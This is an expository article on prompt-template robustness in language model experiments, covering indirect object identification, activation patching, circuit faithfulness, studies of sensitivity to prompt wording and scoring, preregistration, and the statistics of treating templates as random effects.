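# Prompt-template robustness checks in language model experiments, and fixing alternate wordings in advance

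## Templates, wording choices and mechanistic findings

A prompt template is the fixed wording an experiment uses to question a language model, a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To test whether a model can do a task, a researcher typically writes a sentence with gaps in it, fills the gaps a few hundred different ways and scores the answers. Because the wording around the gaps stays the same, the score measures how well the model does with that wording. It may not reflect how well the model does the task in general, because another reasonable sentence for the same task can give a different score. A prompt-template robustness check repeats the experiment with alternate wordings.

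A robustness check shows very little if the researcher tries twenty wordings and reports only the three that agree, even if each of the three is sensible. Some researchers therefore write down their alternate wordings before they run any experiments. This practice comes from research on people, and it carries over fairly easily to experiments on a model's answers. Experiments on the internal parts that produce those answers raise a harder problem, because it is less clear what agreement between wordings would prove.

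### Templates and items

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a small task that can serve as an example throughout. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to study GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. A typical prompt, in the form used by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave".

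The template is what remains when the names, the place and the object come out and leave slots behind. An item is one filling of those slots. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and filled them from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of common words for places and objects. Every filler was exactly one token long, which keeps sentences from the same template aligned position by position. A researcher can vary such a prompt in several ways:

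| What changes | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to | Mary |
| The item | When Alice and Tom went to the school, Tom gave the ring to | Alice |
| The surface wording | While Mary and John were working at the store, John gave the bottle to | Mary |
| The order of the names | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bottle to | Mary |

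Researchers write the order of the names as ABBA or BABA. A stands for the person who receives the object, B for the person who gives it, and the last letter is the answer. The names in the original prompt appear in the order Mary, John, John, Mary, which is ABBA, and the version in the bottom row is BABA. Fifteen surface wordings in two orders make thirty templates.

A reader hardly notices the swap of names, but it can distinguish between two ways of solving the task. A program that repeated the first name in the sentence would get every ABBA prompt right and every BABA prompt wrong. Tests that used only ABBA prompts would not reveal this, even if they added new items or changed "When" to "While".

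Items can also affect results, sometimes more than templates do. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with four wordings and eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. No template's accuracy differed from the overall rate by more than 4 percentage points. Averaging over many templates would have hidden the failures on "the keys", just as averaging over many items hides a template that performs badly.

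### Scoring the answers

The usual behavioural score is accuracy, the share of prompts that the model gets right, but it depends on what counts as right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue each prompt, always taking the most probable token, and counted a success if the first word was the correct name. The model succeeded on 239 of 300 prompts, or 79.7%. Wang and colleagues used an easier test, counting a success if the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in the sentence. It did so 99.3% of the time across 100,000 prompts. The difference in scoring could easily explain much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, because the two teams also used different prompts. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the correct name received 49% of the probability on average, so on many prompts a third word could have been the most probable.

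Researchers who study a model's internals mostly use a finer score. Before a model produces probabilities it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit difference for the running example is

logit("Mary") − logit("John").

A positive logit difference means "Mary" is more probable than "John". Logits are exponentiated when they are converted to probabilities, so the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56. For a prompt with exactly that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

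Suppose four prompts give logit differences of 5, 4, 0.2 and −0.2 between the right name and the wrong one. Accuracy, judged by which name is more probable, is 75%, and the mean logit difference is 2.25. If some damage to the model lowers the first two values to 1, accuracy is still 75%, but the mean drops to 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when scores disagree, partly because it is sensitive to such partial effects and partly because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. They also warn that it can give a false positive when the wrong name's logit falls without the right one's rising, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

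### What a mechanistic finding is

A mechanistic finding is a claim that particular internal parts or directions of a model produce a behaviour. For IOI, the parts are mostly attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Each head outputs a list of numbers for a given prompt, and internal numbers like these are called the model's activations.

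The standard tool for linking activations to behaviour is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. Applied to the example, they go like this:

1. In the clean run the researcher feeds in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and stores the activations. The right answer is "Mary".
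2. In the corrupted run the researcher replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so that Mary now does the giving and the right answer becomes "John".
3. In the patched run the researcher feeds in the corrupted prompt again but overwrites the output of one head with the output that the same head gave in the clean run.

If the patched run moves back towards "Mary", that head carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda put the movement on a scale, with LD for the logit difference between "Mary" and "John":

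patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

The value typically lies between 0, when the patch changes nothing, and 1, when it restores the clean result. For example, if the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run 0, the effect is 3/6, or one half. The researcher repeats the patched run for every head and averages over many prompts.

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, as here, tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can identify different parts of the model. The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which parts are found. Both prompts above are English sentences about a store whose next word should be a name, so the test can't detect any part of the model that handles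 only those shared features. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts with random noise instead of a swapped name, they detected a different set of heads. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that a patching result holds only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain it, which includes the template.

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. The circuit Wang and colleagues found for IOI has 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group, the "name movers", copies the remaining name to the output.

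To test the circuit, they switched off every head outside it. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced it with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar. They had to average separately for each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

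Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces in such a test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write it as

faithfulness = (LD of the circuit alone / LD of the full model) × 100%.

For IOI, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. But Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores depend heavily on seemingly minor choices about how to switch off the rest of the model, and no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices. A high score also doesn't establish that the circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

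Some mechanistic findings concern directions in the activations instead of components. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to answer wrongly. A steering direction is a list of numbers added to the activations during a run to push the output towards some behaviour.

A feature that researchers can detect in a model's activations does not necessarily cause the model's behaviour. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a direction that responded to the word "keys". It was active on 42 of their 61 failed prompts and only 3 of the 239 successful ones, which suggested that it caused the failures. But removing it from the 45 prompts about keys did not improve accuracy, which fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

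### Preregistration and the garden of forking paths

A preregistration is a time-stamped record of hypotheses, materials and analysis that a researcher makes before seeing the results. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* gives it three features: the researcher specifies the design and analysis in advance, posts the plan where others can find it, and afterwards reports all the planned analyses. The last is the easiest to neglect. A dated list of ten templates does not prevent selective reporting if the paper then gives results for only four.

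Preregistration began in medicine, where the registry ClinicalTrials.gov dates from 2000. Clinical trials had long required registration when psychologists took up the idea, as Vaccaro (2026) recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Psychology adopted it after its replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings did not recur when other teams repeated the studies. The best-known figures come from the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers that repeated published psychology experiments and reported the results in 2015. A statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications, and the effects in the replications were about half as large.

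Vaccaro attributes little of this to fraud and most of it to ordinary decisions that researchers can make after seeing the results, such as which data to exclude, when to stop collecting and which outcome to report. She also cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. This fits the idea that preregistration curbs selective reporting, though researchers who preregister may differ from others in other ways.

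Preregistration separates exploratory work, which looks for a hypothesis, from confirmatory work, which tests one fixed beforehand. Suppose a researcher notices in some IOI results that the model does worse on BABA prompts. The hunch may be right, but testing it requires fresh prompts. As *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* explains, a test on the data that suggested the hypothesis is circular.

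Heimersheim and Nanda also use the terms "exploratory" and "confirmatory" for patching, but more loosely. Exploratory patching searches for relevant components, usually one at a time and with narrow variations of a prompt. Confirmatory patching tests a proposed circuit as a whole on a wide range of prompts. They don't require researchers to choose those prompts before seeing any results, so a circuit can pass a confirmatory test partly because of a lucky template.

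In 2013, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described how such luck can affect results without anyone cheating, a problem they called the garden of forking paths. A researcher who runs only one analysis can still be misled if different data would have led to different choices. Each choice looks reasonable at the time, and the reader sees only the analysis that was run.

Experiments on language models involve many choices. Thirty IOI templates, three models, two scoring rules and two rules for excluding odd prompts already make 360 specifications, where a specification is one full set of choices for a run. Vaccaro points out that running another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, while a psychologist has to recruit and pay more people. Post hoc selection, which is choosing the template or specification to report after seeing its result, is therefore quick and inexpensive,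 and it leaves no trace in the published paper.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference does not require preregistration, and that preregistration can even do harm. This objection counts against treating a dated plan as a guarantee of valid inference, but it counts less against using the plan to let readers check whether the researcher chose the reported templates before seeing the results.

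Three questions about wording remain. The first is whether a reasonable change of template moves a result by more than a researcher can ignore. The second is whether choosing the wording late misleads, and if so, how many templates a researcher must try before a false result becomes easy to find. The third is what agreement across wordings shows about a mechanism. Franco and colleagues found different circuits for different forms of the IOI prompt, while Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that circuits that look different can carry out the same computation.

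## Behavioural experiments: how much the wording changes the result

A new wording can change a score for three different reasons. In the prompt about Mary, John and the bottle, a different opening may lead the model to finish the sentence with "John" instead of "Mary", which is a real change in behaviour. The model may instead write "his friend Mary", which names the right person but counts as wrong under a rule that checks only the first word. Or the researcher may have changed the task by accident. If the sentence now reads "someone gave the bottle to", Mary is no longer the only right answer. Accuracy falls in all three cases, so the accuracy figure alone can't distinguish them. Much of the disagreement about how sensitive models are to wording comes from this ambiguity.

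### Equivalent formats and the spread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, made changes too small for any reader to think the task had changed. They treated a prompt as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A small grammar generated equivalent formats by changing the separators, spacing, capitalisation of descriptors and option labels (letters, numbers or Roman numerals, with various brackets). It never replaced a word with a synonym. Each prompt also contained one or five worked examples, which stayed the same and in the same order across formats.

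The experiment covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, mainly on LLaMA-2 and Falcon, two families of open models from that year. For each task the researchers drew ten formats at random and computed

spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format.

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, was 76. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Large spreads remained with five examples instead of one, with larger models, and after instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests).

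The spread is a range, so adding formats can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would widen it by 5 points or more on about 17% of tasks. When they searched 320 formats, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. Because the spread depends on how many formats are searched, comparing these figures with the 7.5 does not show that the larger model is more fragile. A range also describes only the two most extreme formats, not the typical one. Across 500 formats per task, the standard deviation of the smallest LLaMA-2's accuracy was about 4 points on the median task. A researcher who picks one format without looking at results will usually land a few points from the average, which is a problem if the claimed effect is also a few points.

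Changing the prompt format can also reverse which model scores higher. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models led the other by at least 2 points with one format, it trailed by at least 2 points with a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both the lead and the deficit were statistically significant on 1,000 items. The significance tests were valid, but they accounted only for variation across samples of items, not across templates.

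There is also no list of formats that work well across models. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Asking a model which wording to use may not help. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced a dataset for predicting the effect of small rewordings, reports that models can write variants of a prompt but can't predict which ones will work best.

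In one example from Sclar and colleagues, the scoring rule determined which of two prompt formats looked better. The task was to sort short passages by the type of stereotype they contain. Under probability ranking, which selects the valid answer the model assigns the highest probability, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Under exact prefix matching, which requires the model's written output to begin with the right answer, the format with colons did better, by 61.2% to 33.2%.

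Prefix matching also gave wider spreads overall, with medians between 12 and 28 points depending on the model, possibly in part because models often failed to write any valid option. For the Falcon models, accuracy with a given format correlated at 0.93 or more with the share of outputs that contained a valid option, whether right or wrong. At least some of the measured sensitivity therefore came from whether the model replied in the expected form.

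### Thousands of wordings for each question

A researcher who tests only ten formats may happen to draw unusual ones. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) used far more in *DOVE*. They took 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and varied five features of the prompt together: the phrasing of the instruction (13 versions), the labels for the options (six), the separator (seven), the order of the options (six), and the number of worked examples (none or five). This gives 6,552 prompts per question. The public dataset holds more than 250 million outputs from Llama, OLMo and Mistral models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

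OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. This range probably overstates the effect of wording, because one of the six answer orders always puts the right option first. A model that favours the first option would score high with that order and low with others, whatever the wording. Averaging over all the other features gives a more informative figure because it isolates the effect of the instruction's phrasing. For Mistral, the gap between phrasings was then 8 points.

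Habba and colleagues also compared the score from each benchmark's original prompt with the average score over all the alternatives. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Mistral's score with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above that average in 35 subjects. Most papers use the original prompt, which for this model was not representative of the reasonable alternatives.

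Adding worked examples to the prompt consistently reduced the variation, but ranges of more than 20 points remained on the plotted datasets. There were also questions that a model got wrong with every prompt tried. Failure with every prompt is much better evidence that the model can't do something than failure with one template, so multiple wordings are useful for more than finding an average.

The small models and the scoring method both limit these results. Habba and colleagues matched each output to the answer option closest to it in meaning. This allows for odd phrasing, but it also assigns an option to replies that contain no choice, so a rambling answer is scored much like a guess.

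### How much of the spread comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring causes most of the reported sensitivity to wording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each and scored the answers in two ways. First, they used the usual methods, comparing the probabilities of the options for multiple-choice questions and matching text for open questions. Then they used an LLM judge, a second language model that sees the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer.

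Text matching can penalise a correct answer for its wording. For a question about a story, the reply "Fifty years" gets only half marks against the reference answer "50 years". Scoring by probabilities also has a problem, which may come from the templates. One template asks the model to reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that complies will start with "I", so the probabilities of the option labels at that point may be a poor guide to which option it will choose.

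With the usual scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Rescoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. It also helped the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether different templates rank the models in the same order. They used a rank correlation averaged over all pairs of templates, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation:

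| Benchmark | Models ranked | Usual scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The results on MATH support their case better than the large improvements do. The usual scoring for MATH already simplifies expressions and checks whether two answers are mathematically equivalent, and it gave stable rankings without a judge. The remedy is to mark correct answers as correct whatever their form, and a judge is only one way to do that.

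The judge model can also introduce errors. Replacing the original judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini left the ARC-Challenge results almost unchanged for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its standard deviation was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

Some sensitivity to wording remained even with better scoring. The correlation on GPQA Diamond was still poor at 0.50, although with only four models a single swap in the ranking changes it a lot. Human marking gives stronger evidence. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each answered with all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. This share was 86% for ARC-Challenge and 52% for GPQA Diamond. These figures overstate the models' consistency, because answers that are all wrong can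 still differ from one another.

Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge can therefore stay almost constant across templates while about one question in seven switches between right and wrong, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Researchers can ignore these switches if they only need a benchmark total, but not if they want to know why a model answered a particular question correctly, since that answer may depend on the template.

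The objection seriously weakens claims that chat models are wildly unstable. Its effect on the results of Sclar and colleagues is less clear, because they mostly tested models without instruction tuning and showed them worked examples of the expected answer. Hua and colleagues didn't rerun those experiments. Work on model internals also often uses models without instruction tuning, such as GPT-2 small, and scores logits at one position instead of a finished reply. Scoring one position is fairly safe for indirect object identification, because the prompt ends exactly where the name belongs. It would be less safe with a template that makes a word like "the" or "his" likely before the name.

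### Wording compared with information

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested whether the wording of a prompt matters more or less than the information it contains. They used codebooks, the written instructions researchers give to human assistants who sort texts into categories. In one task, the model read 493 messages from a voting game and rated how many steps of strategic reasoning the player used, from 0 to 3. A minimal prompt named the levels in one line, while a full prompt reproduced the codebook, with definitions, the rules of the game and the theory behind the levels.

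With GPT 5.4, released in March 2026, agreement with the human coders rose from 47.4% for the minimal prompt to 81.3% for the full one. Rewording the prompt by translating it into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than 1 point for all four models tested, when the prompt contained no worked examples. Every prompt specified the same structured output, from which a program could read the label directly, so differences in parsing can't explain either result.

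The full instructions made little difference in another task, where the model had to decide whether a message in a game contained a promise. They raised GPT 5.4's agreement only from 73.2% to 74.2%, presumably because the model already knew what a promise is. The reasoning levels, by contrast, are a technical notion from game theory that a one-line prompt doesn't explain.

Çelebi and Penczynski also compared four other layouts with their standard one, from headings with bullet points to plain text, on three tasks and four models. With the full codebook, 2 of the 48 comparisons were statistically significant. With the minimal prompt, 12 were, half of them on the smallest model, and the same layout could help in one task and hurt in another. They conclude that sensitivity to wording probably comes from prompts with too little detail or from small models.

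This fits their data well, but they counted a difference as significant only at p < 0.001, a strict threshold that even a 3.4-point gap on the 493 messages did not meet. Their test also detects only changes that go mostly in one direction. If a new wording corrects 20 answers and spoils 20 others, the test shows no difference, so their null results are compatible with the changing verdicts that Hua and colleagues found on individual questions. They also describe their material as a best case, with precise codebooks and messages written under fixed rules. Results might differ for tweets or interviews.

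Some verdicts would change without any rewording. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which researchers ran the same prompt on the same items 30 to 50 times, and 8% to 12% of the classifications changed between runs. A comparison of two wordings therefore needs repeated runs of the unchanged prompt as a baseline, or researchers will attribute ordinary noise to the wording.

The two prompts behind the 47.4% and 81.3% results ask for the same labels, but only one explains what the labels mean, so the gap between them is not the kind of wording effect that matters for a robustness check. If a set of alternate wordings included both prompts, their disagreement would reflect the missing definition, and the average of their results would describe neither.

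### Wordings that change the false positives

Accuracy counts all errors equally, which can hide a wording's effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which two kinds of error need separate counts. The researchers add a steering direction for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. In control trials they inject nothing. The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model reports an injected thought, and the false-positive rate is the share of control trials in which it does.

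A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. In one comparison, the version of Gemma3-27B without instruction tuning reported an injection in roughly 40% of the trials that had one and in 42.3% of the control trials, so the 40% is not evidence that it could detect injections.

The researchers wrote seven versions of the prompt and tried them on the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B and on the larger Qwen3-235B:

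| Variant | What the prompt does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Gives a 50% chance of an injection and asks about an "injected thought" | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | Invites the model to discuss any concept it likes if it detects nothing | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Skeptical | Claims a 20% chance (really 50%) and urges caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
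| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises naming a concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Structured | Demands a fixed "Detection: Yes/No" reply | Detection suppressed in Gemma3-27B but not in Qwen3-235B |
| Hints | Describes injections as "strong associations" | Lower detection, more false positives |
| Unprompted | Doesn't mention injections and asks "Notice anything unusual?" | Lower detection, more false positives |

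With the hints, the detection rate fell and the false-alarm rate rose, so the model became worse at telling the two kinds of trial apart. If the wording had only made the model more likely to say yes, both rates would have risen. A score based on detection alone would have missed the rise in false alarms.

The unprompted variant is harder to interpret. With no information about injections, the model has to determine what counts as unusual, which is arguably a different question. The structured variant changes the reply format, but the format can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B handled it.

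Two of the variants test whether the model claims to detect a thought only because the injection makes it more likely to talk about bread. The alternative prompt lets it talk about bread either way, and the anti-reward prompt penalises it for doing so. The model still detected the injection under both prompts, with no false positives. These variants are more informative than another paraphrase of the original prompt because each could have exposed a particular mistake.

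The abstract reports moderate detection "with 0% false positives across diverse prompts and dialogue formats". This holds for the original prompt and several variants, but not for the hints or the unprompted version. Among the dialogue formats, false positives stayed at zero when the researchers removed or reversed the usual user and assistant roles, but appeared when they rewrote the exchange as a conversation between two named characters or a scene in a story. The paper reports these failures in its main text, so readers can check the claim against all the wordings.

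## Statistical theory: what one template and late selection do to an estimate

If a researcher runs 10,000 items through one template and accuracy is near 50%, the textbook standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is half a percentage point. That figure accounts for chance in the choice of items but not in the choice of wording. Sclar and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 4 points across formats, so another reasonable template could easily have given a score 4 points away. This error arises even if the researcher never tries a second wording. Choosing the template after seeing the results adds a different error, which biases the estimate towards the result the researcher hoped for.

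### How template and item errors add up

Suppose each answer's score is a sum of three parts:

score = overall mean + template effect + item error.

The overall mean is the average over all reasonable templates and items. The template effect is how much one template raises or lowers the average, and it is the same for every item used with that template. The item error covers everything else, including the item's difficulty and how a particular wording affects that item specifically.

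Now take an average over T templates and N items, where N counts all the items in the study and each template gets different ones. Variances of independent errors add, and averaging T independent effects divides their variance by T, so

variance of the estimate = σ_T²/T + σ_I²/N.

Here σ_T is the standard deviation of the template effects and σ_I that of the item errors. For answers scored right or wrong at an accuracy near 50%, σ_I is about 50 points. If σ_T is 4 points, then 10,000 items on one template give a variance of 16 + 0.25 and a standard error of 4.0 points. Ten templates with 1,000 items each give a variance of 1.6 + 0.25 and a standard error of 1.4 points. Both designs need 10,000 runs of the model, so the only extra work in the second is writing nine more templates.

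| Templates | Items in total | Standard error from items only | Full standard error | How often an items-only 95% interval contains the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 87% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 53% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 19% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 53% |

With one template, collecting more items makes the reported interval less trustworthy, because the interval shrinks around the average for that template rather than the average across templates. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in a simulation built on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The simulation replaced the voters with one judge model and one prompt. The usual 95% intervals did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000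 they contained the true value only 78% of the time. The choice of judge caused part of this error, so wording alone would have caused less.

A template standard deviation of 4 points is probably high for current models on well-specified tasks. In Messing's test on MMLU exam questions, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. At that value, 10,000 items on one template would give a standard error just under 0.9 points instead of 4.0. But the estimate depends heavily on which wordings count as the same task. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and produced many replies that ran on until they hit the length limit. Had he kept it and counted the unfinished replies as wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance instead of 2.7%.

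Models also differ in how sensitive they are to wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The average gap between the best and worst version was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Because GPT-4o reworded individual questions rather than a shared template, these gaps are only a rough guide to σ_T.

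### Using the same items with every template

Many researchers put the same 1,000 items through all ten templates instead of drawing new ones each time. The study then has 10,000 answers but only 1,000 independent draws of item difficulty. The item error has to be split into lasting difficulty, with standard deviation σ_D, and the reaction of a particular item to a particular template, with standard deviation σ_R. With n distinct items,

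variance of the estimate = σ_T²/T + σ_D²/n + σ_R²/(nT).

If difficulty and reaction each make up half of the item variance in the example, the standard error is 1.7 points instead of 1.4, but the researcher can see which answers change with the wording. Romanou and colleagues used such a design to split the variance in correctness into between-item and within-item parts. The within-item part was up to half of the total for some models. They ran each prompt once, so that part includes some noise that would have appeared without rewording.

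A model's average score can stay almost constant from one template to another while its answers to individual items flip, as happened with Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the variance of the template averages separately from the variance across templates for each item. It calculates the per-item variance only on items that the model gets right with at least one template, because items that the model always gets wrong have zero variance and would make it look more robust than it is.

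### Comparing a model with and without a component

Most mechanistic findings rest on a contrast, such as the model's score with an attention head intact minus its score with the head removed. Let a_t be the amount by which template t shifts the intact score, and b_t the amount by which it shifts the score after removal. Then

effect with template t = average effect + (a_t − b_t).

Take the prompt that opens "While Mary and John were working at the store". If this opening raises the logit difference by 0.5 whether or not the head is there, the 0.5 cancels and the wording has no influence on the finding. The variance that matters is therefore that of the effect across templates:

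σ_effect² = σ_a² + σ_b² − 2rσ_aσ_b,

where r is the correlation between the two shifts. If both have a standard deviation of 4 points, the effect varies by 0 points when r is 1, by 1.8 when r is 0.9, by 4.0 when r is 0.5 and by 5.7 when r is 0. So a contrast can be much more stable than the scores behind it, but it can also be less stable. The 4 points from behavioural experiments can't simply be carried over, and the researcher has to measure the effect itself on several templates.

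The shifts might not cancel, for ordinary reasons. If the intact model already performs at chance with some template, removing a head can hardly lower the score further. Whether the shifts cancel also depends on the scale. Suppose the logit difference is 4 with one template and 2 with another. If removing a head lowers both by 1, the effect is constant in logits, but it is 25% of the original for the first template and 50% for the second. If removal lowers both by a quarter, the share is constant and the effect in logits varies. Patching effects and faithfulness are both ratios, so a finding may look stable on those measures and unstable in raw logits, or the reverse.

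A comparison between two models has the same structure. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. An agent works through a harness, the program that supplies its system prompt and tools and runs it step by step. A harness that helped every model equally would leave the gaps between models unchanged. Across 17 models and six harnesses, the part of the harness effect specific to each model had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the harness's contribution to the gap between two models has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals, which allowed only for reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing's intervals, which also included variation across tasks and harnesses, overlapped for all 16. Changing the harness alters much more than rewording a sentence does, so templates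 will often matter less.

### Templates as fixed or random effects

Whether σ_T²/T belongs in the margin of error depends on what the researcher claims. "The model scores 50% with this template" is a claim about one wording, so the template is a fixed effect and the standard error is 0.5 points. If the researcher claims that "the model can do this task half the time", the claim also covers other wordings. The tested template is then a random effect, meaning a sample from the templates the researcher might have used, and the standard error is 4.0 points.

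Psychologists who study language have argued about this for decades. Coleman complained that many studies of verbal behaviour have little scientific point if their conclusions hold only for the specific words used, and that researchers rarely ran tests that would support broader conclusions. In 1973 Herbert Clark called generalising without such tests the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. If people in an experiment read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, recruiting more readers gives a better estimate for those 40 words, but it can't show whether the 20 nouns were unusually easy. Similarly, adding items to a single template in a language model experiment gives a better estimate for that template, but it can't show whether the template is unusual.

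The usual test in Clark's field, F1, compares the size of an effect with how much it varies between readers. A second test, F2, compares it with the variation between words. Clark proposed a combined figure that allows for both:

min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2).

If F1 and F2 are both 6, each passes the usual 5% threshold, which is a little above 4 in a study with a few dozen readers and words. But min F′ is only 3, which does not pass. An effect can therefore pass a separate test for each source of variation and still be doubtful when a researcher allows for both at once.

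Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that F1 and F2, which each ignore one source of variation, could in extreme cases produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. The example with 4-point template effects is about that extreme. If the overall mean is exactly 50%, a researcher who tests 1,000 items on one template will wrongly report a departure from 50% in 47% of studies, and one who tests 10,000 items will do so in 81%. These errors occur without any selection, because the researcher has applied a test about one template to a claim about the task.

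Forster and Dickinson also found that min F′ is very conservative when the words hardly differ, so it will miss real effects. Treating templates as random also makes real effects harder to detect when there are only a few templates, because the researcher must estimate σ_T from the same few results. If the averages from three templates have a standard deviation of 4 points, a 95% interval for the overall mean extends 9.9 points either way. With ten templates and the same standard deviation, it extends 2.9 points.

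Raaijmakers (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected that psychologists had misunderstood Clark's criticism and that careful design removes much of the problem. Researchers can match the words in the two conditions, or counterbalance them so that each word appears in both conditions for different readers. An ablation experiment does something similar by default, since every prompt goes through both the intact and the altered model. This controls for some templates being easier or harder overall, but it doesn't remove σ_effect², the variance that arises when a component matters more with some templates than with others.

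In *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni extended Clark's criticism beyond words. He argued that psychologists routinely treat the people in a study as a sample but rarely do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even though they clearly intend their conclusions to apply beyond the ones they used. He said this can greatly inflate false positives, and that many broad verbal claims in psychology have little connection to the statistics used to support them.

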